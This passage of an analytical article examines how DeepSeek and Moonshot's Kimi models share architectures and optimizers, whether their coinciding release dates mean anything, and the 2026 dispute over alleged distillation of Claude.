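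It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek drew on Moonshot's work for V4.1-Flash's "Agent Team" mode, in which a lead agent creates teammates, gives them tasks and combines their work. Moonshot had promoted its agent swarm since K2.5, but DeepSeek doesn't cite the K2.5 report for this mode, though it cites it elsewhere. Other companies had also built agent teams by then, so the resemblance alone isn't evidence that DeepSeek followed Moonshot. In DeepSeek's preliminary tests, teams did better than single agents at every time limit. On ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild whole programs, 30.0% of the team's attempts succeeded within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent.

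### K3 as a rival

DeepSeek lists scores for K3 on 16 tests. V4.1-Flash did better on 13 of them, with less than a sixth of K3's active parameters. The models tied on one maths test, and K3 scored higher on GPQA Diamond's science questions (92.9 to 90.9) and on Humanity's Last Exam (43.5 to 36.8). V4.1-Flash had its largest leads on difficult command-line tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 (31.2 to 12.6).

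DeepSeek's comparison with K3 is more careful than its comparison with K2.6. K3 has an entry in the bibliography, and DeepSeek now marks which scores on Humanity's Last Exam cover only the text questions. DeepSeek also tested V4.1-Flash in eight harness configurations, and the model's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, ranged from 65.5 to 74.2. K3's score of 67.5 falls within that range. DeepSeek used the test's official harness for the 74.2 in its main table, but doesn't say how K3 was tested.

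### The claim about DeepSeek's January papers

The methods in DeepSeek's mHC and Engram papers, which circulated in January 2026, before V4, give little support to some press reports that the papers drew heavily on Kimi's work. mHC modifies ByteDance's Hyper-Connections, and the documented influence went from DeepSeek to Moonshot, which tested mHC for its AttnRes paper.

Engram combines hashed tables of short phrases with a gate, and no part of this design matches a Moonshot method. Counting short phrases is also one of the oldest techniques in language modelling. The Muon optimizer would be the most likely link to Moonshot, but an optimizer is a tool for training the test models, and neither paper is about optimizers.

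### DeepSeek's sparse attention in K3.1 Pro

The clearest new adoption came in November, when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model kept K3's 69 KDA layers but replaced the gated MLA in the other 24 with a gated version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek had used in V3.2. In K3.1 Pro, DSA selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, or about 0.2% of a million-token text.

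Moonshot adopted the older DSA even though CSA had been public for more than six months. DSA selects from entries that MLA already stores, so Moonshot could probably add it to K3 without redesigning the cache. CSA would have required a new kind of entry. DSA doesn't shrink the cache, but that matters less in a model where only 24 of 93 layers have a cache that grows. Moonshot had suggested combining sparse and linear attention in the Kimi Linear paper.

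Z.ai has combined the two labs' work more thoroughly than either lab has. Its GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's MLA and DSA, and has a four-stream mHC residual path.

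## How commentators read the coincidence

Commentary on the April releases began with their dates. V4 came out on the morning of 24 April, and that evening 董 wrote that Kimi and DeepSeek had now "collided" five times. 董 thought that one or two collisions might be chance, but that the teams now had an unspoken understanding and that open publication had let both move faster than planned. An unnamed industry insider told 董 that the two labs were taking turns attacking overseas closed models.

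钛媒体's *取次硅谷懒回顾，半缘DeepSeek半缘Kimi*, a July 2026 column by She Zongming, gives a similar list of collisions but attributes them to healthy competition. Machine Heart's *How DeepSeek and Kimi's Open‑Source Collaboration Is Redefining China's AI Landscape* describes the methods the labs share, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and Muon, alongside their different strategies for long texts.

AI Proem's *Part 1* extends the idea to the whole country, with a headline that V4 makes Chinese labs look like "one mega-lab". It argues that the labs still compete for customers, but that DeepSeek increasingly does the groundwork on architecture and efficiency while Moonshot concentrates on long context and agents, and each uses what the others publish. This goes too far, because the two labs have developed rival attention designs and rival residual connections, and neither has compared them at full scale,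 as a single lab very likely would have.

Other commentators saw the labs as competitors. When Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) described it as part of a "domestic arms race" ahead of DeepSeek's next model. The personal site Own Your Mind told readers to look at "the divergence, not the convergence", because Moonshot charged premium prices while DeepSeek competed to have the lowest. This was only partly true when V4-Pro launched, since its input price was nearly twice K2.6's. It became more accurate in May, when DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent. That cut the price to $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, according to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026).

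China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* wrongly presents V4 as the first use of Muon at trillion-parameter scale. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 with Muon nine months earlier. The newsletter doesn't mention any connection between Moonshot and V4's optimizer.

### The list of collisions

董 names only the first and latest of the five collisions, while 钛媒体 lists four. The table gives their dates, using submission dates for the two attention papers.

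| DeepSeek | Moonshot | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | About two hours |
| NSA paper, 16 February 2025 | MoBA paper, 18 February 2025 | Two days |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 30 April 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview, mid-April 2025 | About two weeks |
| V4 preview, 24 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | Four days |

The first pair contradicts one of 董's own examples of borrowing. 董 writes that Moonshot borrowed R1's approach to reinforcement learning for k1.5, but Moonshot can't have learned it from the R1 paper, which came out the same day as the k1.5 paper. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, but without a paper. Both labs were more likely following OpenAI, whose o1 model had shown in September 2024 how much long reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning, could improve a model.

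The two February papers are closer in content than any other pair. Both describe ways to reduce computation by dividing the earlier text into blocks and processing only the promising ones.

In Moonshot's MoBA (Mixture of Block Attention), the layer averages the keys in each block and scores block *i* by the dot product

*s*(*i*) = *q* · mean(*k* in block *i*),

where *q* is the current token's query. The layer then attends to the individual tokens in the highest-scoring blocks and in the current block. The averaging is cheap but can hide a relevant token. If a block has two keys, (4, 0) and (−4, 0), their average is zero, so a query of (1, 0) gives the block a score of 0 even though one of its tokens would score 4.

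DeepSeek's NSA (Native Sparse Attention) compresses each block with a small learned network instead of taking a plain average. It also uses the compressed blocks both to select which blocks to read in full and as a source of information themselves. Each layer computes attention separately over the compressed blocks, the full tokens of the selected blocks and a window of recent tokens, then combines the three results with learned weights.

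Neither lab can have copied the other here, because two days is far too short and Moonshot was already using MoBA to answer long requests in the Kimi chatbot. The similarity didn't last. DeepSeek used compression, selection and a recent window again in V4's Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), while Moonshot switched to linear attention and returned to sparse attention only with K3.1 Pro, using a DeepSeek design.

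The theorem provers (models that write computer-checkable proofs) are the weakest example of the coincidence, because they came out two weeks apart, which is a long time in a field with so many new papers.

### How surprising the dates are

Two labs that publish often will sometimes publish together by chance. Between 20 January 2025 and 24 April 2026, a period of 459 days, DeepSeek released about eight general-purpose language models, counting updates, and Moonshot about six. That makes 48 possible pairs. If the dates were random, each pair would have a chance of roughly 8 in 459 of falling within four days of each other, so the expected number of such pairs is

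48 × 8 / 459 ≈ 0.84.

Releases from the two labs coincided twice, R1 with k1.5 and V4 with K2.6. With an expected number of 0.84, two or more coincidences would occur about one time in five. Even that estimate is too low, because the period was chosen to start and end with a coincidence.

The published lists also count papers and specialised models, which makes close release dates far more common. If each lab put out one notable release a month, or about 15 over the period, chance alone would produce around four pairs of releases within four days of each other and around 15 pairs within 15 days. A commentator who counts every release and doesn't set the maximum gap in advance can therefore compile a list of matches even if the timing is random.

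Release dates are not random either. The week of V4 was crowded with releases, and Zhihu Frontier's *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6* covers models from Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent as well as the two discussed here. These five developers make ten possible pairs, but nobody wrote about a secret understanding between Xiaomi and Tencent, for example.

DeepSeek is also unlikely to have planned its release date around Kimi. One Zhihu contributor wrote that V4 had been delayed for months, and ChinaTalk suspected in *DeepSeek V4* (2026) that a training run had failed. Moonshot could have rushed K2.6 out to get ahead of V4, which was widely expected, but there is no public evidence that it did.

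The matching subjects are harder to put down to chance than the dates, and they need an explanation. The two labs released work on reasoning models within weeks of each other, and did the same with sparse attention and theorem provers.

### Four explanations

Learning from each other's publications can't explain the dates, because a lab needs months to use what it reads. It would explain delays and copied details, and both are present. Kimi K2 came seven months after the DeepSeek-V3 report, V4 came fourteen months after Moonshot's Muon paper, and K3.1 Pro came eleven months after DeepSeek-V3.2, whose sparse attention it uses. K2 also has the same latent-vector size as DeepSeek-V3, and V4 uses Moonshot's rule for rescaling Muon's updates. Two labs working separately from first principles would be unlikely to agree so closely.

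Shared outside sources don't fully explain the overlap in Muon and Hyper-Connections. Both methods began outside the two labs, but DeepSeek took Moonshot's rescaling of Muon as well as Jordan's original method, and Moonshot tested DeepSeek's constrained form of Hyper-Connections rather than only ByteDance's. Shared sources better explain the overlap between R1 and k1.5, which both followed o1, and the four-bit number format in K3, which OpenAI had used before DeepSeek.

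**Scarce chips.** The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) describes a long-running debate over whether China can match American models despite its limited access to advanced chips. 董 describes efficiency as both labs' response to that limit. The shortage does affect their ability to serve customers. China AI Dispatch quotes a DeepSeek notice that V4-Pro's capacity was very limited because the company lacked high-end computing power, and that its price should fall once Huawei's new systems shipped in volume. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

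A shortage of chips explains why both labs worked on attention and the cache, but it can't explain why they would arrive at the same solution. When they worked separately, they mostly arrived at different ones, such as Moonshot's linear attention and DeepSeek's CSA. The explanation is also weaker because labs with free access to chips don't ignore these methods.

The scarcity of DeepSeek's training chips is disputed. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. It also notes that DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 report. The omission is weak evidence for the officials' claim, since DeepSeek would also have commercial reasons not to name its chips.

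Rivalry could explain the release dates, perhaps even the two hours between R1 and k1.5, because a lab watching its competitor can release a finished model a day or a week earlier than planned. Proof would have to come from inside the companies, such as a schedule changed after one lab heard of the other's plans. Rivalry doesn't seem to explain why either lab would give its methods to a competitor.

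Labs can have a commercial reason to release their weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that an open release "unlocks" the computing capacity of other companies, which can host a model that its developer lacks the hardware to serve. Moonshot still sells access to its models itself. Chan was discussing weights, not technical reports, but the reports make a model easier for other companies to run and adapt, and they presumably also help a small lab recruit. Openness can therefore be a way of competing, so the friendly and hostile readings of April 2026 conflict less than they seem to.

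The evidence fits a mixture of explanations. Learning from the other lab's publications best explains why Kimi uses MLA and DeepSeek uses Muon. Shared problems and sources explain much of the overlap in subjects, and chance and a busy calendar mostly explain the dates.

### Other labs that use the same methods

The same kind of exchange could involve other labs, including ones outside China. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the best test case. It describes a 688-billion-parameter model that the Korean company SK Telecom trained as part of a government programme to reduce reliance on foreign AI. The model's design falls almost exactly between those of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

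| | DeepSeek-V3 | A.X K2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Routed experts | 256 | 256 | 384 |
| Expert groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | Muon |

SK Telecom cites DeepSeek for MLA and V3.2's sparse attention, and Moonshot's findings for its choice of 64 attention heads. It also improved on DeepSeek's training method. DeepSeek first trains the indexer, the small network that picks which tokens to read, to imitate full attention. SK Telecom trains the indexer on its own selections from the start, which is much faster, and found a negligible difference in results. Its model scored 62.80 on LongBench, a test of long texts, before the switch to sparse attention and 62.99 after it. This is a cleaner test than any in the V4 report because it compares the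 same model before and after the switch, although the model also had some further training in between.

A.X K2 complicates the scarce-chips explanation. SK Telecom trained it on 512 Nvidia B200 processors, which Chinese labs can't legally buy, but had them for only about 70 days. Pre-training took roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate (6 × 33 billion active parameters × 8.2 trillion tokens), about half as many as Kimi K2 and a sixth as many as V4-Pro. SK Telecom had collected 16.2 trillion tokens of text but had enough computing time to use only about half of it. A lab with the best chips can still be short of computing power, so every lab has a reason to want an attention design that needs less computation.

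Z.ai is also part of this exchange. Its GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and DeepSeek later cited GLM-5 for two training methods. A Zhihu contributor quoted by Zhihu Frontier thinks the whole Chinese field has been converging since DeepSeek's early 2025 publications, to the point where "even Tencent" has caught up.

Methods have also moved between China and the United States. The American company Arcee AI trained its open-weight Trinity models with Muon. PyTorch, which began at Meta, includes Moonshot's scaling rule as an option. V4 and K3, in turn, both use techniques from American companies.

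### What US labs disclose

The leading American labs may use these methods too, but outsiders can't tell. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish test scores and safety evaluations for their best models but say little or nothing about attention designs or optimizers. OpenAI and Google also offer smaller open-weight families, as Scientific American notes, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model in July 2026. Borrowing looks like a Chinese habit partly because outsiders can see it only between labs that publish their methods, and openness has become "the norm" among Chinese companies, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

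The difference is one of degree, though, since Moonshot disclosed about as little of K2.6's training as an American lab would.

The blog post *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, September 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI must have adopted DeepSeek's cache compression, because they now charge much less for rereading text that is already in the cache. The figures below are in dollars per million tokens.

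| Model | New input | Cached input | Cached as share of new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 5% |

Both companies halved the price of cached text relative to new text, as one would expect if their caches had shrunk. But cheaper storage or a decision to match a competitor could also explain the cuts. Even if the caches did shrink, either company could have found its own way to compress them. The price cuts are therefore not the "proof" of adoption that the blogger calls them.

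### The dispute over distillation

A very different reading of Chinese progress is that much of it comes from American models. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of large-scale distillation of Claude, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. The entry in Gwern Branwen's *'DeepSeek' directory* summarises the accusation as more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts.

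The White House took up the complaint in April, within about a day of V4's release, when it announced measures against foreign companies' "improper" use of American models, according to China AI Dispatch. By then, all the leading American labs had made similar accusations against Chinese firms, CFR reports.

K3 revived the argument in July. The day after its launch, *문샷 키미K3 2.8조 파라미터, 오푸스4.8만 넘고 페이블5엔 밀려* (송, 2026) relayed the view that distillation could not explain the model. On 24 July, 钛媒体's *杨植麟和Kimi，拿了DeepSeek的旧剧本* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told a congressional hearing that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's model. A detailed account of the dispute by 字母榜 four days later mentions warnings to policymakers from Anthropic and OpenAI but no such testimony.

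The replies that 字母榜 describes came mostly from other American companies:

- On 22 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that good Chinese open models should be used and that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them.
- On 24 July 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend.
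- On 27 July, when Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic still had not signed. Amodei answered that the company had never wanted a general ban on open weights. He still favoured action against industrial-scale distillation, limits on chip exports to China and safety tests for all powerful models.

None of these respondents denies that distillation took place. The signatories objected to using it as a reason to restrict open models in general, and OpenAI could sign while continuing to warn Washington about Chinese distillation. 字母榜 points out that all the parties also have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open one.

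The value of 16 million conversations depends on the stage of training. If each had 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Fine-tuning needs far less data. SK Telecom's entire fine-tuning set for A.X K2 has about 9 million examples, so 16 million answers from a stronger model could make a real difference, even divided among three companies.

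Claude's answers could not have supplied the methods that the two labs share, because they don't reveal how its attention layers work or which optimizer trained it. DeepSeek also published MLA in May 2024, well before the period of the distillation accusations. Distillation might explain other things, such as how well the models write code or use tools. K2.6's large and unexplained gains on agent tests could have come from distillation or from more reinforcement learning by Moonshot itself. An outsider would need Anthropic's records of the conversations and Moonshot's training data to tell which, and neither is public.
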